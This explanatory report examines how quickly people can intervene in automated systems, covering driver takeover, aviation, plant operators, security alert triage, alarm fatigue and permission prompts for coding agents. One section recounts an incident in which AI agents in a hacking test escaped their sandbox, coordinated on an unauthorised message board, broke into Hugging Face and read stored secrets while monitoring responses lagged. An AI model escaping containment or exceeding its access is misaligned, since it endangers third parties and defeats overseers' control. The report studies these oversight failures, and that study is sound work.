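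Conditions that raised the average time also tended to widen the spread (the correlation was 0.82), so the slowest drivers' times tended to rise by more than the average. In the illustration above, suppose that holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the median and lengthens all the other times in proportion. The share of drivers who miss a five-second budget then doubles, from 20% to 40%.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers may have taken much longer than these averages, and that collisions are the outliers. They also note that the analysis measured how soon drivers intervened, not how well. The fast responses could therefore include a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane.

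Newer work suggests that drivers need several more seconds after they first touch the controls. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but some concluded that this was too little. Recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. From a sample of these studies, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average recommended margin of another 6 seconds. Drivers use that margin to work out what is around the car and to steer or brake under control.

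There is little evidence from real roads. Only 5 of the 129 studies in the earlier analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and calculate that they took 1.14 seconds on average. But the drivers were most likely trained testers who were watching the road, so this average is little help in estimating how long an owner who is watching a film would take.

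A carmaker can't freely extend the time drivers get to take over. At 130 km/h a car covers about 250 metres in seven seconds and more than 430 metres in twelve, so its sensors would have to recognise the problem from that far away. Drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and add a margin. That could work for the end of a motorway, which the car can foresee, but hardly for a ladder that falls off a lorry.

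When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, the aircraft whose software pushed the nose down before two crashes, it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted push within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

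The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the nose-down movement alone, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it and would also set off several other warnings. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, the control column shook and the crew had conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The captain countered the software more than 20 times, but the crew never switched off the motor it used to push the nose down. Countering the push takes only a trained reaction, but pilots have to diagnose the problem before they know to switch off the motor, and four seconds was never a realistic allowance for that. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

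### How much a control-room operator counts for

Operators of nuclear and chemical plants usually have minutes rather than seconds to respond, but safety analysts still don't assume that they will respond correctly. The analysts credit operators with preventing a certain share of accidents, and they reduce that share to zero when time is short.

A handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 contains the best-known figures. They estimated how likely a control-room crew is to have failed to diagnose an abnormal event after a given time:

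| Time since the first clear signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |

These estimates rest largely on expert judgement, and they leave out the time needed to carry out the response. Still, they explain why nuclear designers in many countries follow a 30-minute rule, under which the plant must cope with the first half-hour of a fault without operator action. Britain's nuclear regulator likewise expects automatic systems to handle faults that need a response within about 30 minutes.

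Chemical companies use a method called *layer of protection analysis*, which estimates how often an accident would happen and then how much each safeguard reduces that rate. Analysts commonly assume that an operator who responds to an alarm prevents at most nine accidents in ten. Even that assumption requires a clear alarm that does not depend on the failed equipment, a simple action and enough time. The industry's 2001 guide to the method puts the operator's chance of failure at 10% to 100% with ten minutes to respond, and at 1% to 10% with forty.

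Suppose the solvent tank would overflow once every 10 years with no safeguard. An operator with forty minutes to respond might reduce that to once in 100 years. The operator with six minutes gets no credit in the calculation, so the estimate stays at once every 10 years, even if he sometimes prevents an overflow. The company then has to install another safeguard, such as an automatic shut-off. If the shut-off fails one time in 100, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

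Banks, hospitals and software companies could adopt the same habit cheaply. If nobody has measured the response time, or the slower responses take longer than the time available, the risk assessment should treat the person as absent.

### Intruders in computer networks

Much of the damage from a break-in to a computer network may happen near the start, before anyone notices the intruder. The security firm CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they break into to a second. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. In the cases that Mandiant, another security firm, investigated in 2024, the median intruder had been inside for 11 days before anyone found out. Both firms sell protection against intruders and count only the cases they see, so these figures are rough guides to what other organisations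 face.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and sees agents reaching the internet |
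| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that there is no need to stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders find that agents have taken over a shared software service, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
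| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents and informs Hugging Face |

The time available to intervene depends on what counts as the first sign of trouble. OpenAI had two weeks from the alert of 27 June. But once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, a responder had less than 13 hours, on a Saturday, before the agents gained administrative access across several groups of machines.

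Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later got out through a different flaw, in a test that began after OpenAI had closed the first one. But the responders had already seen that agents were passing messages to one another. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of this when the tests resumed. People had noticed the messages and had enough time to act, but they failed to understand what the messages meant and decide how to respond. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

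During the attack, no person could have kept up with the agents' individual actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' records at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly took part. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the only source for the response times is the company's own account.

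Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that spread over a weekend. The company used AI to detect it and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would normally have taken days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT firm's summary of the company's later and fuller account, puts the busiest day at 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. It also reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the high priority they needed. The agents' activity ended on 13 July after the security team cut off their network access. This human intervention worked, but the agents had already taken credentials and private data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

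At OpenAI, five and a half hours passed between the alert of 19 July and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI has since decided that its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A response that took the full hour would be fast enough for an attack that takes 13 hours to spread, but too slow for an intruder who moves on after 29 minutes.

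OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this is easier to claim in hindsight. The staff who received the alert might also have decided, as on 27 June, that there was no need to stop. The new rule about pausing therefore looks more valuable than the earlier alert, because a test now pauses when there is doubt, whereas previously it continued.

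### What to do when the budget is too short

If people can't respond in time, asking them to be quicker rarely helps much. The organisation can instead let the machine act first, slow it down, make its actions easier to undo, or decide in advance what happens when nobody responds. Each of these options has drawbacks when the machine is wrong.

It makes sense to let the machine act at once and have a person review the action afterwards when waiting would be worse than a mistake. For example, security software might disconnect any computer that starts to encrypt files in bulk, as ransomware does, and an analyst might then reconnect any that are not infected. If the software mistakes a hospital's nightly backup for an attack, the hospital loses the use of that computer until the analyst reconnects it. The reviewer's speed therefore still matters, but it limits the damage from false alarms rather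 than from attacks.

Delay gives the reviewer more time but also holds up every correct action. If a bank holds 1,000 unusual payments for four hours to catch five frauds, it also delays 995 legitimate payments. It is often less disruptive to work in stages, where the machine acts on a small part first and people check the result before it continues.

In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, many of which had to be repaired by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited two hours before continuing, withdrawing it after 78 minutes would have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike afterwards introduced staged releases for such updates. However, staged releases leave the last customers exposed for longer when an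 update closes a security hole that attackers are already using.

Making an action reversible gives people more time to intervene usefully. A program that keeps deleted files in a recycling bin for 30 days, instead of erasing them immediately, gives its owner 30 days to notice a wrong deletion. Somebody still has to notice the mistake, and other people are left uncertain whether the action will stand. If a bank could take back any payment within a week, the builder from the earlier example could not safely spend the customer's £14,000 on materials until the week was over.

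A default is what the system does if the person doesn't respond. Train drivers in many countries have to press a pedal or button regularly, and the train brakes if they don't. OpenAI is building a similar system that would automatically end a test if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time.

The cost of a default depends on how often alerts are false. Suppose a needless stop costs a laboratory £5,000 in lost work and a real intrusion that continues costs it £1 million. Stopping is then the better default if more than about one alert in 200 is real. If only one alert in 1,000 is real, the laboratory would lose about £5 million to needless stops for every £1 million it saved, and it should improve its alerts before automating the response.

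A default also needs a safe state to fall back on, and a driverless car in a tunnel may not have one. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. If staff know the system will stop by itself, some will leave more of the alerts to it.

### Acting only when the pilot would be too late

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose their bearings, concentrate on a target or black out in a hard turn. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which could not help an unconscious pilot.

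The newer system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. It does this only at the last moment when the manoeuvre can still work. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes with pilots who fly low on purpose. The pilot can also override it.

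In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up as the student was regaining consciousness. The instructor had noticed the problem, understood it and made the right decision, but he could not control the student's aircraft.

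By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are better evidence than most rescue stories because investigators can use the recorded flight data to work out whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. But like other rescue stories, they leave out the failures.

A needless pull-up could put the aircraft in the path of another one or spoil an attack. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. They accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes that an earlier, more intrusive manoeuvre would have avoided.

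The software on the 737 MAX also took control without the pilots' approval, but it relied on a single sensor, pushed the nose down repeatedly and left the crew only seconds to work out how to stop it. The F-16 system makes one brief correction when doing nothing would almost certainly be fatal. Its designers had made mistakes rare and short, so they didn't have to assume how fast the pilot would respond to one.

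## Choosing which alerts reach the person

A reviewer may not have time to deal with a hundred alerts in one day, so someone has to decide which cases the software sends her. Sending more cases can lead her to stop fewer real problems, because most of the extra alerts are usually false and can use up her time and reduce her trust in the alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

The *base rate* is how common real problems are among all the cases a system examines. Suppose a company's network produces 10,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them belong to attacks. A detector flags 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. On an average day it flags 9.5 attacks and about 100 harmless events, so its *precision*, the share of its alerts that are real, is just under 9%.

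This detector is 99% accurate, meaning it classifies 99% of events correctly, but one that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real problems the detector flags and *w* the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, its precision is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

When real problems are rare, the false-alarm rate *w* affects precision far more than the detection rate *d* does. Even if the detector found every attack, its precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

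The company could instead choose a stricter threshold, at which the detector flags 80% of attacks and 0.2% of harmless events:

| Per day | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 9.5 | 8 |
| Harmless events flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Precision | 9% | 29% |
| Review time at six minutes per alert | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| Flagged attacks that the analyst recognises (assumed) | 60% | 90% |
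| Attacks stopped | 5.7 | 7.2 |

The analyst stops more attacks with the strict setting, even though that setting misses more. The sensitive setting would do as well only if she recognised 76% of the attacks in its longer queue, and lack of time alone could prevent that. She can open only 80 of the 109 alerts in an eight-hour shift, so even if she recognised 90% of the attacks she opened, she would stop only about 6.3 attacks. People also tend to miss rare things.

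Human review misses some attacks even when there is time to review every alert. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that acts automatically on any alert the analyst doesn't review. When the analyst's capacity rises from 12% of the alerts to all of them, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks that the system acts on also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the model's analyst recognises 90% of attacks and dismisses the rest.

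A second analyst would let the company keep the sensitive setting. If the two of them recognised 90% of the flagged attacks, they would stop 8.6 a day, more than under the strict setting. Whether they would reach 90% depends on why people respond poorly to long queues.

### Overload or learned disregard

One explanation of alert fatigue is overload, meaning that people receive more alerts than they can think about and so rush or skip some. A second analyst would then help a great deal. The other explanation is that people learn that most alerts are false and stop treating them as a reason to act. A second analyst would not change that, because each analyst would still see more than ten false alerts for every real one. A stricter threshold should help in either case, so we could not learn from its success which explanation was right.

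It can be reasonable for people to ignore alerts after many false alarms. If checking an alert costs £5 of an analyst's time and one alert in 1,000 is real, checking pays only if a missed attack costs more than £5,000. Checking can also be risky, as when a nurse leaves one patient to look at another's false alarm. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) calls such disbelief rational given a history of mostly false alarms, but catastrophic when an alarm is real. Telling people to be more vigilant would mainly make them spend more time on worthless alerts, so the organisation has to improve the alerts themselves.

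The best attempt to separate the two explanations is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Their software issued about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. Earlier studies had found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts.

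The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to their acceptance of reminders. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, which suggests that overload depends more on how many alerts clinicians face at once than on how busy they are overall. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats for the same patient. This fits with clinicians learning to disregard reminders, since repeats seldom contain new information.

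Ancker and colleagues also asked whether people get used to an alert over time. They followed six new reminders and found no general decline in responses. Only responses to a flu-vaccine reminder peaked early and later fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. In an earlier study that they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

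These results are observational, and nobody checked which of the million or so alerts were useful. Many overrides were probably right. For example, a doctor may know that her patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble.

Asking people whether they feel fatigued is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In the hospital interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue from the record system's alerts because staff did not rely on them. On a questionnaire, that answer would look like a good result. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This could mean that exposure matters little, or that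 the nurses who heard the most alarms had stopped noticing them.

### Pressing P to proceed

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, writes in Military Times that the machine often stopped with a poorly explained error message and the operator had to press the P key to proceed. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in their 1993 investigation that a therapist at one clinic saw about 40 such stops on some days, almost all of them harmless.

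In Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the machine stopped a few seconds into a treatment, and its screen wrongly indicated that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P to resume, and the machine stopped again. She repeated this until it would no longer resume. By then the patient had received a severe overdose.

The case shows that the operator could not have prevented the overdose by paying more attention to the message, because nothing in it distinguished a dangerous fault from the usual ones. This is a narrower conclusion than Dickerson's, that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure. Earlier models had physical safety devices to block an overdose, but the manufacturer had replaced these with software. Patients' safety then depended partly on an operator pressing a key without knowing whether the fault was dangerous. Permission prompts for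 AI agents can have the same weakness.

### What false alarms consist of

An organisation has to find out where false alarms come from before it can reduce them. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, did this for five intensive-care units in San Francisco. They recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

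The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and judged 89% of them false. Even the true alarms often required no action. The monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. But those 12 were life-threatening, so the hospital could not switch the alarm off.

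A few patients and settings caused many of the alarms. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms the researchers examined, because the monitor misread weak signals from some of the electrodes. Another patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. His heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130, and no nurse had raised the limit for him. Training staff to respond faster would have done little to fix either problem.

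The same problem has appeared in other hospitals and in later years. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts from newer monitoring devices. In 30 of them, the effects were mainly negative.

Large organisations employ or hire a *security operations centre*, a team that watches their computers for signs of attack. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false. Other estimates were lower, and one survey respondent found 50 real threats in every 200 alerts.

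According to the interviews, most of these "false" alarms are *benign triggers*: the detector correctly recognises a pattern, but the pattern is harmless in that organisation. One analyst had a customer that apparently sold folding tables, and every sale of a "drop table" raised an alarm because attackers use the command "drop table" to delete databases. The analysts could not turn off the rule, since it might catch a real attack. Telling the software what the customer sells might help, but a stricter threshold would not.

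The interviews also suggest that incentives add to the noise. Some centres work for outside customers and fear looking incompetent or being fined if they miss something, so their analysts pass on almost anything suspicious. This protects the centre but moves the problem to the customer.

In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues think the staff may have been sceptical of the new software. Target had also switched off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically, as organisations often do when people distrust alarms. Unreliable alarms can therefore discourage organisations from automating the response, as well as making people less likely to respond themselves.

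The interviews are good evidence that benign triggers exist and annoy analysts, but the sample is too small, non-random and concentrated in Britain to show how common these triggers are. The volume of alerts is better documented. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from a single centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. At six minutes each, one day's alerts would take about 1,000 people a full shift to handle.

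### Fewer and better alerts

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that never lead to action. In the San Francisco units, more than a third of the alarms that Drew and colleagues examined were for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a moderately fast rhythm that needs no treatment in hospital even when the alarm is correct. None of these alarms was linked to a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The hospital had chosen an audible warning over the manufacturer's default of a silent text message, and could have removed thousands of audible alarms by restoring the default.

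When an organisation removes irrelevant alerts, people may override a smaller share of alerts without becoming more attentive. At a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. Removing alerts could have caused that fall by itself. If pharmacists overrode 930 of every 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without changing their behaviour. The hospital would still have saved them time, but to find out whether they had also become better at spotting dangerous prescriptions, it would have to count the ones that got through.

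Grouping or suppressing repeated alerts is often safer than deleting a whole type of alert, but how safe it is depends on the alert. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who had overridden a drug warning for a patient overrode 99.9% of later repeats for that patient, so suppressing those repeats would remove almost nothing that clinicians act on. Clinicians accepted about one in eight repeated reminders after overriding the first, perhaps because a later visit was a better time to give a vaccine. Delaying repeated reminders would make more sense than suppressing them.

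Security software can group many alerts into a single suspected attack. *From Logs to Tactics* tested such a system on noisy data from a NATO exercise and reports that it greatly reduced the number of items to review without dropping a critical threat. But exercises contain many attacks in a short time, so the result may not apply to an ordinary week.

A second source of information can also confirm an alert before it reaches a person. Suppose the company's sensitive detector sends an alert only if another system also flags the event, which happens for 85% of the detector's real alerts and 10% of its false ones. The analyst then gets 18 alerts a day, and 45% of them are real. This is more precise than the strict setting and finds slightly more attacks, 8.1 a day compared with 8. Requiring confirmation works only if the two systems make different mistakes. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues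 interviewed trusted alarms of this kind more, especially when they had written the rules themselves.

Delaying alarms can also help, because many false ones soon stop. In the one San Francisco unit that used alarms for reduced blood flow to the heart, 91% of them ended within a minute, although the condition they are meant to detect lasts at least that long. A one-minute delay would prevent those false alarms, but it would also leave staff a minute less to respond to every real case.

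Ranking alerts by consequence puts the costliest cases first, even if they are unlikely. A 2% chance of losing £500,000 is an expected loss of £10,000, while a 50% chance of losing £2,000 is an expected loss of £1,000. A queue ranked by likelihood would put the second case first, although its expected loss is smaller.

In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals that used the same drug-interaction warnings. One sorted the warnings into three levels of severity, and the other showed them all the same way. Clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe warnings at the first hospital and 34% at the second. But the first hospital's software made clinicians change the order before continuing, so the 100% reflects that requirement more than their attention to the warnings. The moderately severe warnings offer a more useful comparison because clinicians could dismiss them,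 and compliance was still higher at the first hospital, at 29% against 10%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence for severity levels and for software that suppresses unhelpful alerts still comes from single-site studies.

### Limits on the rate of alarms

In July 1994, two operators at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, in the 11 minutes before an explosion that injured 26 people. Partly in response, a British industry association published a guide to alarm design, EEMUA 191. Later American and international standards (ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682) adopted similar targets.

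The targets allow each operator about 150 alarms a day in normal operation, or roughly one every ten minutes. The standards set the manageable maximum at about 300 a day. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, which should be rare. About 5% of alarms should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. The nurse with two intensive-care patients hears more than twice as many alarms as the targets recommend.

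These limits rest mainly on experience and judgement. No experiment has shown that operators catch a much smaller share of problems at 300 alarms a day than at 150. A plant could also meet the target by deleting useful alarms. Still, with a limit, designers have to justify each new alarm because it uses part of a fixed allowance. Without one, each department can add any warning that seems sensible on its own.

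Other industries, such as security and banking, should base their limits on the hours their reviewers have available rather than copy the limit of 150 alerts a day. The company's 109 alerts a day would fall within that limit, but they take 11 hours to review.

### Letting software close alerts

Organisations increasingly let software decide which alerts a person needs to see. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the largest live trial. The system learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts that they would very probably have closed. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts at a commercial security centre and closed 61% of them. The reported false negative rate, normally the share of important alerts that a system wrongly closes, was 1.36%.

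In the data used to develop the system, analysts had investigated about 13% of alerts. If they investigated the same share in live use, 1.36% would be more than 5,000 alerts in six months. Many of these may have concerned attacks that analysts were already investigating because of other alerts. Two of the three researchers worked for Sophos, the company that ran the centre, so an independent replication would be valuable.

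A system that imitates analysts also learns their mistakes, and a test that compares it with their decisions counts those mistakes as correct. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of a security centre, who judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct reason. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but an error rate near one in six would make analysts' past decisions a doubtful guide to which alerts software can safely close.

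Newer systems use large language models, which can look up further evidence before they decide. Researchers have mostly tested these systems on recorded or simulated attacks. The last column of the table applies each result to the company's sensitive detector, which flags 9.5 attacks a day.

| System | Attack alerts wrongly closed | Attacks still in the analyst's queue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | 3% | 9.2 |
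| Filter in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | 36–53% | 4.5–6.1 |
| Five common agent designs (Tsegai and colleagues) | 40–70% | 2.8–5.7 |
| Redesigned agents (Tsegai and colleagues) | 3% | 9.2 |

The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) also removed 73% of the false alerts. The company's analyst would then get 36 alerts a day, about a quarter of them real. If she recognised 90% of the attacks among them, she would stop 8.3 a day, more than with the strict threshold.

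With the worse filters, the analyst would stop fewer attacks than with no filter at all. In the earlier example, she stops 5.7 attacks without a filter. If she recognizes 90% of the attacks that reach her, a filter has to leave at least 6.3 in her queue to match that. Neither the filter in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) nor any of the five common designs leaves that many. The *Dynamic Reasoning* filter removed about 90% of the false alerts in its simulation, so the analyst would have had a short queue and no sign that attacks were missing from it.

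*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines why the common designs fail. The agents often closed an alert because a search had returned nothing, even though they might have searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, this corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 correct ones.

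The redesigned version has one agent propose a decision, another challenge it and a third judge between them, and it requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but the test may have been easy in that 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity. A one-line instruction to pass on everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The other five attack alerts apparently included both alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights, probably the most serious step in the attack.

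Similar caution applies to high scores on balanced test sets. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of the alerts were real attacks, a far larger share than most analysts see. On a second set with only five attacks, it missed one.

Independent evidence from working security centres is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 87 core studies, finds little rigorous evidence on costs and benefits. It describes a field study in which 45 analysts at a single organisation had access to GPT-4, now an old model, for ten months. They sent it 3,090 queries, about seven per analyst per month, most often to understand computer commands. According to Conklin and colleagues, the analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and rarely to reach a verdict.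 This suggests that language models can help with triage without closing alerts, but it doesn't show how safely they could close alerts on their own.

### Checking what the software closed

When software closes an alert, usually nobody looks at it again. An organisation can tell that the queue is shorter, but not whether any of the closed alerts were attacks. Someone therefore has to review a sample of them.

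*APHRODITE* describes an early system, ALAC, that regularly sent randomly chosen alerts to the analyst instead of processing them automatically. Conklin and colleagues propose a similar approach for submarine crews, in which every alert the software handles is saved for later audit and people must review some of them at regular intervals. They have not tested this.

Sampling closed alerts can measure the filter's error rate but will rarely stop an attack. Suppose software closes 10,000 alerts a day and one in 1,000 is a real attack. An auditor who checks 100 random closures a day needs ten hours a day and finds one attack about every ten days, while the software closes alerts for ten real attacks every day. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the organisation needs about 3,000 random checks that find no attacks, or 300 hours of work.

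It can get more from those hours by checking some groups of alerts more often, such as new types of alert, those involving important machines and those the software classified with the least confidence. It should still choose part of the sample at random, because the software may misclassify an unfamiliar attack with high confidence. Whenever staff discover an attack by other means, they should also search the closed alerts for it. Any alert the software closed about that attack is an error that a random sample would probably have missed.

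## Asking people to approve an AI agent's actions

A *permission prompt* appears when an AI agent is about to do something, usually something the user asked for, whereas an alert appears when software has found something suspicious. Developers who use coding agents, which write and test software on their computers, may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to remove old build files and rebuild her program. The agent reads her project without asking permission, then proposes the command `make clean && make` and waits for her answer. She can approve the command, approve it and all similar ones in future, or reject it.

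Nearly all approval requests are harmless, because the software asks about whole types of action, such as running a command, whether or not anything looks wrong. The developer also wants the work to continue. Unlike an analyst, whose job is to investigate alerts, a developer has to interrupt her work to study a prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One complained that clicking something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

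### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of approval prompts. It later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users can have a high approval rate even when they review carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and no others approves 99.9%. Users who reject 3% are probably turning down many safe commands that they don't want.

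By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without a machine check, many users would therefore realistically have no check at all.

Developers also admit to approving actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. Of these users, 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Reviewing the code can't make up for careless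 approval, because a command can delete data or leak a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Developers who knew of the risks did not seem to review actions more carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages are rough.

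Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and 107 answered their questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Most (77%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is sensible when attention is limited, but it only works if the prompt makes the danger clear.

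### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people stop. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with an AI agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

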